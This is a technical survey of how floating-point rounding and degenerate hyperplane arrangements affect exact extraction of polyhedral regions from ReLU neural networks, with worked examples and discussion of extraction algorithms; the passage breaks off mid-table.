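# Floating-point and degeneracy problems in exact polyhedral extraction from ReLU networks

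## What is extracted from a ReLU network, and what would make the extraction exact?

A ReLU network is a neural network whose only nonlinear operation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Its other operations are additions and multiplications by fixed weights. The network is therefore piecewise affine, meaning that its input space divides into finitely many polyhedra (flat-sided regions, possibly unbounded), and on each of them the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Exact polyhedral extraction converts a trained network into a list of these polyhedra with one affine formula each, or into a decision tree whose leaves hold the same formulas. One main use is on networks that control physical systems, because it is easier to prove things about affine formulas on polyhedra than about the original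 network.

"Exact" here describes an idealised network that computes with real numbers. The program that steers the aircraft or robot rounds after nearly every operation, and so does most extraction software. A proof about the extracted list of regions may therefore not apply to the program. The causes include solver tolerances, hyperplanes in degenerate positions, regions without volume, and rounding in the program itself.

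### From layers to polyhedra

*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) defines the network recursively, layer by layer. The input x is a vector of n numbers. The first layer computes W₁x + b₁, where W₁ is a weight matrix and b₁ a bias vector, to get one number per neuron, called the neuron's pre-activation. It then applies ReLU to each pre-activation separately and passes the result, z₁, to the second layer, which computes W₂z₁ + b₂ and applies ReLU again. The last layer omits the ReLU. A hidden neuron is on at x if its pre-activation is positive, and off if it is zero or negative. The activation pattern of x is a string of N ones and zeros that records which of the N hidden neurons are on and which are off.

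Once the pattern is fixed, the nonlinearity disappears. ReLU multiplies the pre-activation of an on neuron by 1 and that of an off neuron by 0, so a whole layer of ReLUs acts as a diagonal matrix D₁ of ones and zeros. The pre-activations of the second layer become

W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂D₁W₁)x + (W₂D₁b₁ + b₂),

which is an affine function of the original input. The coefficients in the two brackets on the right are the folded weights. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, build the same products under the name of effective weight matrices. Every further layer adds one more multiplication, and folding the output layer gives the affine map Cx + d that the network computes for all inputs with this pattern.

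The same coefficients describe where the pattern holds. A neuron with folded weights a and constant c is on where a·x + c > 0 and off where a·x + c ≤ 0. N neurons give N linear inequalities, and the inputs that satisfy all of them form the pattern's region. Extraction tools usually write every inequality as non-strict. Vincent and Schwager justify this for the network's output by noting that the pre-activation is zero on the boundary, so the neuron outputs zero whether it counts as on or off.

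N neurons allow 2^N patterns, but most of these impose contradictory inequalities and so never occur. Vincent and Schwager put the number that do occur closer to N^n for n inputs. They report that it can reach 10^5 to 10^6 within a given input set for networks of a few hundred neurons. Definitions of a region also vary slightly. *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the largest connected sets on which the network is affine, and such a set can span several patterns. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, although both of its neurons switch at 0. Below, a region means the set of inputs that share one pattern.

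### A network with three intervals

The network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) has one input and two hidden neurons, with pre-activations x and x − 1. The two neurons give four activation patterns to try.

| First neuron | Second neuron | Inequalities | Region | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x ≤ 0 and x ≤ 1 | x ≤ 0 | 0 |
| on | off | x > 0 and x ≤ 1 | 0 < x ≤ 1 | x |
| on | on | x > 0 and x > 1 | x > 1 | x − (x − 1) = 1 |
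| off | on | x ≤ 0 and x > 1 | empty | none |

The graph is flat at 0, climbs to 1, and stays there. In the equivalent decision tree, the root tests whether x > 0. If not, the output is 0. If so, a second node tests whether x > 1, and the output is 1 if it is and x otherwise.

Monke and colleagues build such trees for networks of any depth. Each hidden neuron gets one level of the tree, and each node at that level tests the neuron's folded pre-activation against zero. The folded weights depend on the path to that node, because the earlier tests determine which neurons are on. Without pruning, the number of nodes doubles at each level, so hidden layers of two and three neurons give 32 leaves, many of which may be unreachable. In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) add a split only where inputs exist on both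 sides. They show that the size of the tree then grows polynomially with the width of the widest hidden layer.

### Why anyone converts a controller

Checking safety on a single region means checking whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution. Suppose the unsafe outputs y are those with Ay ≤ b. Inside the region, y = Cx + d, so an input leads to an unsafe output exactly when ACx ≤ b − Ad. Any input that satisfies both these inequalities and the ones that define the region is a counterexample, and if there is no such input, the region is safe. Vincent and Schwager's method moves from each region to its neighbours and can stop at the first unsafe one.

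Extraction is even more useful for control systems, because a controller's output changes the state of the system, and the new state is the controller's next input. If the system's dynamics are also piecewise affine, the next state is an affine function of the current one on each region. Standard methods can then find equilibria and compute the set of starting states from which the system settles into one of them. Vincent and Schwager did this for a system that taxis an aircraft down a runway using camera images, where the closed loop had about 100,000 regions.

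Chang and colleagues studied controllers that choose the highest-scoring of a few discrete actions. They compared verifying the tree with verifying the original network on two standard control exercises. The tree was up to 21 times faster to verify on MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must get up a hill, and up to twice as fast on CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole. They propose verifying the tree and using the network at runtime, which is sensible but means that the proof is about the tree rather than the network that runs.

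### Linear programs, two ways to store a polyhedron, and arrangements

A linear program maximises a linear expression over all points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. There are three possible outcomes: the expression has a maximum, which the solver returns with a point that attains it; the expression grows without limit; or no point satisfies the list. A tool uses the last outcome to discard an empty pattern such as the fourth one in the table. Linear programs are also used to remove redundant inequalities. To test a·x ≤ b, Vincent and Schwager remove it from the list and maximise a·x subject to the rest. If the maximum is at most b, the other inequalities already imply it, as x > 1 implies x > 0 in the third row. Wei and colleagues use linear programs to decide whether a neuron switches anywhere inside a region, and to find the centre of the largest ball that fits in it. In exact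 arithmetic, these tests give a definite yes or no. Ordinary solvers work with rounded numbers and let a constraint fail by a small amount, called the feasibility tolerance.

A polyhedron is commonly stored either in half-space form, as a list of inequalities Ax ≤ b, or in vertex form, as a list of corner points, together with rays if it is unbounded. In the example, the middle interval is either "x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 1" or the two points 0 and 1, and the right-hand interval is either "x ≥ 1" or the point 1 with a ray to the right. Each form suits different operations. Joining the inequality lists of two polyhedra gives their intersection, and mapping the corners of a polyhedron gives its image under an affine map. The two forms can also differ greatly in size, since a cube in ten dimensions has 20 inequalities and 1,024 corners. Folding produces the half-space form directly, and Vincent and Schwager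 use that form throughout. A tool that needs corners has to solve systems of equations to find them, which can introduce more rounding error.

A neuron's pre-activation is zero on a hyperplane, which is a line in the plane and a plane in space. Several hyperplanes make an arrangement, which cuts the space into cells. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz et al., 2025) works through a layer of three neurons with two inputs, whose pre-activations are 2.3x₁ − 1.9x₂ + 0.6, −0.9x₁ − 0.7x₂ + 4.8 and 3x₂ − 5. The three lines make seven regions, although there are eight possible on/off patterns. The missing pattern has all three neurons off. If the third neuron is off, x₂ is at most 5/3. If the first is also off, x₁ is below about 1.12, and at such points the second pre-activation is well above zero. Seven is also the most regions that three lines can make in a plane. In general,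 m hyperplanes in n dimensions make at most C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,n) full-dimensional cells, where C(m,k) counts the ways to choose k of them. They reach that number when they are in general position, which means that any k ≤ n of them meet in a set of dimension n − k and more than n of them never share a point. Parallel or coincident hyperplanes do not satisfy this.

The folded weights of a second-layer neuron change wherever a first-layer neuron switches, so its hyperplane bends there in input space. Huchette and colleagues give an example with two neurons in each of two layers, where only 10 of the 16 patterns occur. Where both first-layer neurons are off, the second layer receives only zeros, so its biases alone determine its pattern and it cannot divide that region further.

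### Rounded numbers

A floating-point number is an integer of at most p binary digits, multiplied by a power of two. *Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023) lists the common formats. The two that matter most here are binary32, formerly "single precision", with p = 24, and binary64, formerly "double precision", with p = 53. The gaps between representable numbers widen as the numbers grow. Binary32 contains every whole number up to 2^24 = 16,777,216, but between 2^24 and 2^25 it contains only the even ones.

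The sum or product of two such numbers usually needs more digits than the format has. IEEE 754, the standard that most processors follow, requires each basic operation to return the exact result, rounded to fit the format. With rounding to nearest, the computed value of a ∘ b is (a ∘ b)(1 + δ) with |δ| ≤ u, where u = 2^−p is the unit roundoff, as long as the result is neither too large nor too close to zero for the format. For binary32, u is 2^−24, or about 6 × 10^−8; for binary64, it is 2^−53, or about 1.1 × 10^−16.

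That bound covers a single operation and gives little information about the error in the final result of many. Boldo and colleagues point out that subtracting two nearly equal numbers can involve no rounding and still give an inaccurate result, because errors already present in the two numbers are large relative to their difference. This is especially harmful for polyhedral extraction because a pre-activation close to zero is often such a difference, and its sign determines which region an input belongs to.

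The order of addition also affects a floating-point sum. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 in binary64. Evaluated from left to right, the result is 0, because 2^53 + 1 needs 54 binary digits and rounds back to 2^53. The paper states this for rounding downwards, but the default rounding to nearest gives the same result. In the order 2^53 − 2^53 + 1, the result is 1. A pre-activation is a sum with one term per incoming connection, often hundreds of them. The order of addition depends on the software library and the processor, and on parallel hardware it can change between runs. Folding also changes the order of operations, because the network multiplies the input by W₁, then by D₁, then by W₂, whereas the extraction tool multiplies the matrices together first. The two results are equal in real arithmetic but generally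 differ in floating-point arithmetic.

### Three functions and two gaps

The phrase "exact conversion of the network" conflates three functions. The real-number network is the function that the stored weights define when computed without rounding. It is well defined because each stored weight is an exact fraction. The running network is the function that the deployed program computes with its number format, order of operations and hardware. Szász and colleagues include all of these in a "deployment environment", and when it varies between runs, they define the output as the set of all possible values. The extracted map is the list or tree that the conversion tool stores, including any coefficients it rounded and the regions it accepted based on its linear programs.

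The three can differ even for a single neuron. For example, ReLU(3x − 1) switches at x = 1/3. Vincent and Schwager scale each inequality so that its coefficient vector has length 1, which here means dividing 3x ≤ 1 by 3. A tool that did this in binary32 would store the breakpoint as 11,184,811/2^25, which is about 0.33333334 and slightly more than 1/3. Suppose the input is exactly this stored value.

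| Function | Output | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Real-number network | 2^−25, about 3 × 10^−8 | 3x − 1 is positive, so the neuron is on |
| Extracted map | 0 | x does not exceed the stored breakpoint |
| Running network, multiply then subtract | 0 | 3x rounds to 1 |
| Running network, fused multiply-add | 2^−25 | 3x − 1 rounds only once, at the end |

The fused multiply-add is a standard processor instruction, and a compiler may use it without the programmer requesting it. So at this input the extracted map is wrong about the real-number network, right by luck about one running network, and wrong about another. An output of 3 × 10^−8 is harmless on its own, but it may be harmful if it determines which of two actions has the higher score.

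The extraction error is the difference between the extracted map and the real-number network. It includes rounded coefficients, displaced boundaries, and regions that the tool lost, merged or falsely added. The execution error is the difference between the real-number network and the running network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, makes the same distinction for a different kind of verification, where rounding must be accounted for separately in the network's execution and in the verifier's own computation. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if it bounds the real-number network correctly, and practically sound if it bounds the deployed network correctly. They add that running a theoretically sound verifier in full precision does not make it practically sound.

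A conversion is sound if every safety property proved for the extracted map also holds for the running network. The stored regions must cover every input the program can receive. Each such input must have a proven bound on the extraction error and another on the execution error, either of which may be zero, and the safety proof must hold with a margin at least as large as their sum. For a controller that picks the action with the highest score, the margin must be between the scores, because a tiny change in a score can change which action is picked. The conversion does not have to be exact. A coarse extracted map with valid error bounds can be sound, but safety proofs based on it will sometimes fail for controllers that are safe.

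Exactness does not guarantee soundness either, as the three-interval network shows. Its folded weights are all 0, 1 or −1, so an extraction tool can store them without rounding, and the extraction error is zero. Under the extracted map, the output never exceeds 1. In binary32 with rounding to nearest, the program agrees with the map at every input up to 16,777,216. At 16,777,218 the second neuron should compute 16,777,217, which binary32 cannot represent, so the value rounds down to 16,777,216 and the network outputs 2. From 2^25 upwards, subtracting 1 leaves x unchanged and the output is 0. The conversion is therefore sound for inputs between −1,000 and 1,000 but unsound over the full range of binary32.

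The published theorems of exact equivalence concern only the real-number network. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) gives perhaps the cleanest statement, that the assignments of values satisfying all of a network's equations and ReLU conditions are exactly the union of one polyhedron per activation pattern, with one affine map on each. Monke and colleagues derive their tree for real weight matrices and inputs. Wei and colleagues prove that their search finds every region with volume, but they set aside boundaries and degenerate cases, and their proof assumes that every answer from the linear-program solver is correct.

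Chang and colleagues likewise define both the controller and the tree over real vectors. Their tree sends an input to the right when the sigmoid of a pre-activation t, 1/(1 + e^−t), exceeds 0.5. For real numbers, this is equivalent to t being positive. In binary64, however, the sigmoid of 10^−20 rounds to exactly 0.5, so a program that evaluated the tree literally would take the wrong branch.

These theorems are correct, and without them an extraction tool would have nothing to approximate. But they leave both gaps open, and closing one does not close the other. Murray tested a formally verified robustness certifier that computes in exact fractions, so its own arithmetic adds no error. He still found pairs of inputs that the certifier guaranteed would share a class but that the network, running in binary32, classified differently.

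## When are the hyperplanes degenerate, and what does that break?

Some extraction algorithms assume that the hyperplanes at which neurons switch are in general position. When that assumption fails, the algorithms can return a wrong list of regions even with exact arithmetic.

### General position within a layer and between layers

In the plane, general position means that every two lines cross and no three share a point.

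In *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness*, Grigsby and Lindsey (2020) call a network generic if the hyperplanes of each layer's neurons are in general position in that layer's input space. A neuron whose weights are all zero has no hyperplane, so a single such neuron makes the network non-generic.

A deeper neuron switches along a bent hyperplane in input space, the set of inputs where its pre-activation is zero. The earlier layers divide input space into cells, which are the regions and their faces, edges and vertices. The second condition, transversality, applies between layers and requires that no neuron's pre-activation be zero throughout a cell made by the layers before it. Since a vertex is a cell, a neuron's bent hyperplane in a transversal network cannot pass through a vertex made by earlier layers.

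A network can meet both conditions and still have boundaries that coincide. Suppose the first layer has pre-activations x and y, and the second has ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 1 and ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) − 1. Where y ≤ 0, both second-layer pre-activations equal ReLU(x) − 1, so their boundaries coincide along the ray x = 1, y ≤ 0. *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions* (Masden, 2022) excludes such cases with a stronger condition, supertransversality, which also restricts how intersections of later hyperplanes meet the earlier cells.

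*Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) adopts the same assumptions and describes them as ensuring that pieces of bent hyperplanes are never parallel. This claim is too strong for deeper layers. Where only one first-layer neuron is active, the folded weights of every second-layer neuron are multiples of the active neuron's weights, so all second-layer boundaries in the region are parallel, whatever the network's weights. Parallel pieces that never meet do not break the algorithms described below, which only require that when pieces do meet, their intersection has the expected dimension.

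### What the genericity theorems cover

Grigsby and Lindsey prove that, for any layer sizes, almost every choice of weights and biases gives a generic and transversal network. The exceptions have measure zero, so parameters drawn from a continuous distribution avoid them with probability 1. Lemma 12 in Masden extends the result to supertransversality, and holds even if the weights are fixed and only the biases vary. The proof shifts the hyperplanes of the later layers. Only finitely many pairs of cells can intersect non-transversally, and each pair rules out only the shifts in some lower-dimensional subspace. Any other shift separates all of these pairs, and it creates no new ones if it is shorter than the smallest gap between disjoint cells.

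Neither theorem establishes whether a particular stored network is degenerate. A number format contains finitely many numbers, so the networks of a given size that a computer can store form a set of measure zero, and the theorems would hold even if all of them were degenerate. This matters in practice for coarse formats. If quantisation leaves only the weights −1, 0 and 1, a neuron with two inputs has four possible directions for its line, so any five such neurons include two with parallel lines or one with no line.

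Pruning can also create degeneracies. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, which sets the smallest weights to zero or removes the neurons with the smallest rows of weights. Two neurons with weights (0.9, 0.02) and (0.7, −0.01) have lines that cross, but pruning the small entries to zero makes the lines parallel. The paper proposes a different compression method that reduces the number of regions directly, by shifting biases so that neurons that are almost always off can be removed, and by merging neurons whose activation patterns are highly correlated. Merging may well leave a network less degenerate, though the method finds neurons to merge largely because training produces neurons that switch in nearly the same places.

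Unlike exact degeneracy, near-degeneracy has positive probability even when the weights are random, and the two are often indistinguishable in rounded arithmetic. A layer of 256 neurons with two inputs has 2,763,520 triples of lines. If each triple had a one-in-a-million chance of passing within a tool's tolerance of a common point, we would expect almost three such triples.

Gaines and Bi trained small networks on clustering problems and enumerated every region. A single layer of 16 neurons with five inputs has exactly 6,885 regions in general position, but their counts have a mean of 6,884.87 and a standard deviation of 0.35. Those figures would fit 15 networks, two of them one region short. The linear-program solver may have missed a region because it was too small, even though their code already relaxes the constraint under test to reduce such errors. Degeneracy is a less likely explanation,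 but six hyperplanes through one point would remove exactly one region.

### Where degenerate arrangements come from

Duplicate neurons are the simplest cause of degeneracy. In ReLU(x) + ReLU(2x), both neurons switch at x = 0, and the sum is 3ReLU(x). *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (2026) merges neurons in this way to prove that a network with one hidden layer of m neurons bends along at most m hyperplanes. Until someone merges the duplicates, crossing x = 0 changes two entries of the activation pattern, so a tool that looks for the neighbouring region by flipping one entry gets a pattern that no input produces.

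Opposed pairs such as ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) also share a hyperplane, and engineers often build them in on purpose. Their difference is x, so the pair can carry a value through a layer unchanged, and their sum is |x|. If a neuron counts as off when its pre-activation is zero, both neurons are off only at x = 0, so the pair also creates a region containing just that point.

If all first-layer biases are zero, every first-layer hyperplane passes through the origin. In the plane, m distinct lines through one point make only 2m regions, so the pre-activations x, y and x + y give six regions instead of the seven that three lines in general position make.

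If a neuron's weights are all zero, its pre-activation is the constant b, so the neuron is either on everywhere or off everywhere. If b is also zero, the pre-activation is zero at every input.

A deeper neuron's pre-activation can be exactly zero throughout a region even if none of the neuron's weights are zero. Grigsby and Lindsey give the example of a first layer with pre-activations x and y, followed by a neuron with pre-activation ReLU(x) + ReLU(y). This is zero on the whole quadrant where x and y are both at most 0, so the neuron's "bent hyperplane" has area. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) avoids this by defining the bent hyperplane using only cells on which the pre-activation is not constant, but an extraction program still needs a rule for handling the quadrant. This degeneracy has measure zero among all networks, but it is common in networks without biases, because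 every second-layer pre-activation is exactly zero wherever the whole first layer is off. With two inputs and two first-layer neurons whose lines cross, there is always such a region.

### Lyapunov functions put a vertex at the equilibrium

Degeneracy is common by design in stability proofs. A Lyapunov function V of a system's state is zero at an equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along trajectories. Finding one proves that the system settles at the equilibrium. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment et al., 2026) trains ReLU networks as Lyapunov functions and verifies them region by region. It proves that if a network is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, the equilibrium must be a vertex of the partition. Otherwise, V would be affine along some short segment with the equilibrium in its interior, and because V is zero at the equilibrium, it would be either zero along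 the whole segment or negative on one side.

In p dimensions a vertex needs p hyperplanes, and general position allows exactly that many, so the result does not force any degeneracy. For example, take

V(x, y) = 2ReLU(x) + 2ReLU(y) + ReLU(10 − x − y) − 10.

This equals |x| + |y| wherever x + y ≤ 10, and it exceeds 10 everywhere else. Its three lines are in general position, and only two of them pass through the origin.

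In practice, more than p hyperplanes usually meet at the equilibrium. The obvious way to build |x| + |y| uses two pairs of opposed neurons, so four neurons share two lines. Yarbrough and colleagues hold all first-layer biases at zero throughout training, so every first-layer hyperplane passes through the equilibrium. They also tried zeroing only p of the biases to keep the network generic. They report that training then converged more slowly and less reliably, but give no figures. One of their examples has eight first-layer neurons in the plane and 16 regions, the number made by eight lines through one point. Eight lines in general position could make 37.

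Yarbrough and colleagues' enumeration benchmark includes two such Lyapunov networks, one with three inputs and one with six. Vincent and Schwager's tool RPM returned incorrect results on both, and Yarbrough and colleagues attribute the errors to the many hyperplanes through the origin. Their own tool, which flips all neurons on a shared hyperplane together and does not assume general position, found 8,222 regions in one network and 284 in the other. They were testing a competitor to their own tool, but their explanation fits the geometry.

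### Three lines and a constant that should be zero

Rounding can create a degenerate arrangement or destroy one. For example, three neurons could have pre-activations x, y and x + y − t, where t = 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3. Folding routinely produces constants like t, because W₂D₁b₁ + b₂ is a sum of products of stored numbers.

If t is zero, the three lines all pass through the origin and divide the plane into six regions. If t is positive, there is a seventh region, a triangle with corners (0, 0), (t, 0) and (0, t), where the first two neurons are on and the third is off. If t is negative, the triangle lies on the other side of the origin, and only the third neuron is on there.

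| How t is obtained | Value of t | Regions | Pattern of the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal arithmetic | 0 | 6 | none |
| Stored binary64 values, added exactly | 2^−55, about 2.8 × 10^−17 | 7 | on, on, off |
| Computed in binary64, left to right | 2^−54, about 5.6 × 10^−17 | 7 | on, on, off |
| Stored binary32 values, added exactly | −2^−27, about −7.5 × 10^−9 | 7 | off, off, on |
| Computed in binary32, left to right | 0 | 6 | none |

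None of the three decimals has an exact binary form, so each format stores nearby fractions. In binary64 these fractions add up to 2^−55, but the computed sum is twice that. The stored values of 0.1 and 0.2 add up to a number exactly halfway between two binary64 numbers, and it rounds up. In binary32 the stored fractions add up to a negative number, but rounding makes the computed sum zero.

An exact tool that reads the binary64 weights will report seven regions, which is correct for the real-number network even if the designer who typed the decimals intended six. A tool that folds in binary32 will report six for stored weights that define seven. *Estimation and Comparison of Linear Regions for ReLU Networks* (Wang, 2022) describes an algorithm that combines closed half-spaces and keeps every nonempty combination. At t = 0, it keeps all eight combinations because each contains the origin,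 though two of them are single points.

The triangle for t = 2^−55 has an area of about 4 × 10^−34, so losing it would rarely matter in itself. The error is more serious when an algorithm uses a misjudged vertex to reconstruct the large regions around it, because the algorithm may then get those regions wrong too.

### Building the partition from vertices and signs

Masden constructs the whole partition from its vertices. Each cell has a sign sequence with one entry per neuron: 1 if the pre-activation is positive inside the cell, −1 if it is negative, and 0 if it is zero throughout. In a generic, supertransversal network with n inputs, a k-dimensional cell has exactly n − k zeros. In the plane, a region has no zeros, an edge has one and a vertex has two. Replacing one zero with 1 or −1 gives a neighbouring cell one dimension higher. Replacing all n zeros of a vertex with every combination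 of 1 and −1 gives the 2^n regions around it.

With t = 1, for example, the three lines have vertices at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), with sign sequences (0, 0, −1), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Each sequence expands to four regions. Removing repeats from the twelve results leaves seven patterns, which do not include the impossible pattern (−1, −1, 1).

The regions' patterns alone would not be enough to recover how the regions fit together. Masden constructs two networks, each with two inputs and four hidden neurons, that have the same 17 sign patterns, including the sign of the output. The set where the output is zero is bounded in one network and unbounded in the other.

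The algorithm finds the vertices layer by layer:

1. For each choice of n first-layer neurons, solve the n equations that set their pre-activations to zero. Evaluate the other neurons at the solution to get their signs.
2. For each region made by the layers so far, and for each k from 1 to n, solve for the points where k neurons of the next layer are zero together with n − k earlier neurons whose hyperplanes meet in a face of that region.
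3. Keep a solution if all the other earlier neurons have the same signs there as in the region.

For a fixed input dimension, the running time is polynomial in the number of neurons, at least for randomly initialised networks. It is exponential in the input dimension.

Rounding becomes a problem when the program evaluates the network at a computed vertex, because a pre-activation that should be zero may come out as 10^−16. Masden points out that the program does not need to evaluate those neurons. It computed the vertex by setting n specific pre-activations to zero, so it can record those zeros directly. A small error in the vertex's position does not change the other signs, because a nonzero pre-activation keeps its sign nearby. This argument requires the error to be small compared with the size of the cells.

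At a degenerate vertex the condition fails. When t = 0, all three pairs of lines intersect at the same point, and the third neuron, the one left out of the pair, is also zero there. If the program records all three zeros and expands them, it gets eight regions, two of which do not exist. If it uses the computed sign of the third neuron instead, the result can be worse. For lines with less simple coefficients, each of the three solutions has its own rounding error, so the three computed signs can form eight combinations. Only two of these match a real arrangement, one with t slightly above zero and one with t slightly below.

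One of the other six combinations gives the vertices (0, 0, −1), (0, −1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). Expanding them produces (1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), which cannot both exist, and omits (−1, 1, 1). The omitted region is an unbounded wedge, so a rounding error of 10^−16 at a single point can make the extracted map miss a region of infinite area.

The same can happen near a vertex that is only almost degenerate. If the triangle with side 2^−55 were at (1, 1) instead of the origin, all three of its corners would round to (1, 1) in binary64. The algorithm doesn't check the condition, and the size of the smallest cell isn't known before the extraction. Masden's experiments used randomly initialised networks with two to four inputs and at most two hidden layers, each up to 15 neurons wide. The genericity theorems apply best to such networks, so the experiments provide little evidence of how well the method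 works with trained or pruned weights.

### Subdividing edges

Berzins (2023), in *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision*, stores only vertices and edges, each with its sign sequence. The algorithm starts from a bounded box and adds the neurons one at a time. For each new neuron it does the following:

1. It evaluates the network at every current vertex.
2. It records the sign of the new neuron's pre-activation at each vertex.
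3. It marks every edge whose two ends have opposite signs.
4. It places a new vertex on each marked edge, by linear interpolation between the two ends, and splits the edge there.
5. It joins the new vertices in pairs, with one new edge across each two-dimensional face that the neuron's hyperplane cuts.

The last step relies on a hyperplane normally crossing exactly two edges of any bounded two-dimensional face it cuts. For each marked edge, the program lists the faces around it by replacing one zero of the edge's sign sequence with 1 or −1. A face that the hyperplane cuts then appears exactly twice in these lists, and the program joins the two new vertices that belong to it. The program never stores the faces, and it handles millions of cells in seconds on a consumer graphics card. Methods that cut each region separately compute the same vertex up to 2^(n−1) times. Sharing one stored vertex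 avoids that repeated work and prevents neighbouring regions from having slightly different copies of it.

To validate the implementation, Berzins evaluated the network at every vertex found and checked the neurons that should be zero there. The largest deviation was about seven orders of magnitude smaller than the width of the box. That is close to the unit roundoff of binary32, so the computed vertices are about as good as single precision would allow. But Berzins calls this test necessary but insufficient, and it does not measure the error in the vertices' positions. It also covers only the vertices the program found, so it would not reveal a missing edge or region.

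The algorithm assumes general position, and in particular that no existing vertex lies on the new hyperplane. Suppose that the box is −1 ≤ x, y ≤ 2, that the lines x = 0 and y = 0 are already in place, and that the next neuron has pre-activation x + y. At the origin its sign is 0. The lower-right rectangle has these corners:

| Corner | x + y | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | + |
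| (2, −1) | 1 | + |
| (0, −1) | −1 | − |

The line x + y = 0 crosses this rectangle from the origin to (1, −1). Only the bottom edge has ends of opposite sign, so step 3 marks one edge instead of two. In step 5 the rectangle therefore appears only once, and the program has nothing to pair it with and omits the new edge. The upper-left rectangle fails in the same way. The algorithm succeeds if t is the computed binary64 value of 5.6 × 10^−17 instead of the exact value, because the pre-activation at the origin is then slightly negative. Every step works, and the program returns seven regions. Berzins lists non-generic arrangements as future work.

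### Perturbing the network

One remedy is to move the hyperplanes slightly before extracting. By Masden's lemma, adding a small random number to every bias makes the network supertransversal with probability 1. Some layers may still not be generic, because the hyperplanes of duplicate neurons become parallel instead of coincident, and zero rows of weights stay zero. Removing these degeneracies requires either perturbing the weights too or first merging duplicate neurons and folding constant neurons into the next layer's biases.

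The size of the perturbation is hard to choose. If it is too small, the new cells are no larger than the rounding error, and the program mishandles them just as it mishandled the degenerate vertex. If it is larger than the smallest gap between cells that did not meet before, it can change parts of the partition that were correct. For some networks, there may be no size that avoids both problems.

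Symbolic perturbation avoids this choice by treating the shift as infinitesimal, meaning smaller than any positive number. A simple version for edge subdivision counts every zero sign as negative, as if the new neuron's bias were lowered by such a shift. In the example above, the edges from the origin to (2, 0) and (0, 2) then have ends of opposite sign. Step 4 places both new vertices at the origin, step 5 finds its pairs, and the program returns seven regions, one of which is a triangle whose three corners coincide. The other six have the right inequalities and formulas, so the extracted map still equals the real-number network. However, the program must recognise exact zeros, which generally requires exact arithmetic.

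A random perturbation of nonzero size changes the function. In a network with one hidden layer and output weights vᵢ, changing the hidden biases by δᵢ changes the output by at most the sum of |vᵢ||δᵢ| at any input, because ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers. In deeper networks, the later weight matrices can amplify the change, so the bound has to include them. If the safety proof has a margin larger than this bound, one can count the perturbation as part of the extraction error, and the proof still applies to the original network.

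The number of regions is a poor test of whether the function has changed. *The Geometry of Limits in ReLU Function Spaces* (2026) distinguishes the partition that a set of weights defines from the places where the function bends, and notes that different weights can give the same function with different partitions. Merging two duplicate neurons removes a neuron without changing the function, whereas perturbing an opposed pair changes it. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is the straight line x, but ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x − ε) has a flat step of width ε.

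If a property holds with no margin, even a tiny perturbation of the network can break it. The function V(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else, as a Lyapunov function must be. Lowering the bias in the second ReLU from 0 to −ε makes V zero on the interval from −ε to 0, and raising it to ε makes the minimum of V equal to ε. Neither perturbed function is a Lyapunov function for an equilibrium at 0, so a verifier run on the perturbed network would wrongly reject a valid V.

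For a controller, a simpler solution is to perturb the weights before deployment, test the controller again, and use the perturbed weights for both extraction and deployment. The perturbation then adds no extraction error, because the polyhedra are extracted from the same network that runs.

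## Do boundaries, ties and regions without volume matter?

Perturbing a network either removes its regions without volume or gives them volume. Many extraction tools discard these regions instead. Discarding them is harmless when the network's output is continuous and the remaining polyhedra include their boundaries. It can cause errors when a controller chooses between discrete actions, because the action can change abruptly at a boundary.

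### How a region loses its volume

For the opposed pair ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), the pattern with both neurons off occurs only at x = 0. If the network has a second input y, the same pattern covers the line x = 0. The point and the line are lower-dimensional regions, which contain inputs but have no volume in the input space.

Only off neurons can cause a nonempty region to have no volume. An on neuron contributes a strict inequality, which cuts a polyhedron with volume down to either nothing or a piece that still has volume. The off neurons' inequalities have to force each other to hold with equality. In a network with one hidden layer, this happens when the pre-activations of some off neurons with nonzero weights, each multiplied by a positive number, add up to zero at every input. The simplest case is the pair x and −x. The pre-activations x, y and −x − y also add up to zero, so these three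 neurons are all off only at the origin, although no two of them are opposed.

If some input turns on all the neurons in a one-layer network, the sum is positive at that input, so the network has no lower-dimensional regions.

### Six definitions of a region

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, compare six definitions of a linear region that researchers use. Their example network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and no biases. The first layer computes p = ReLU(x), q = ReLU(y) and r = ReLU(−y). The second layer computes a = ReLU(−p + q − r), b = ReLU(q) and c = ReLU(r). The output is a − b + c, which simplifies to max(−y, min(0, −x)).

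Seven activation patterns occur:

| First layer | Second layer | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
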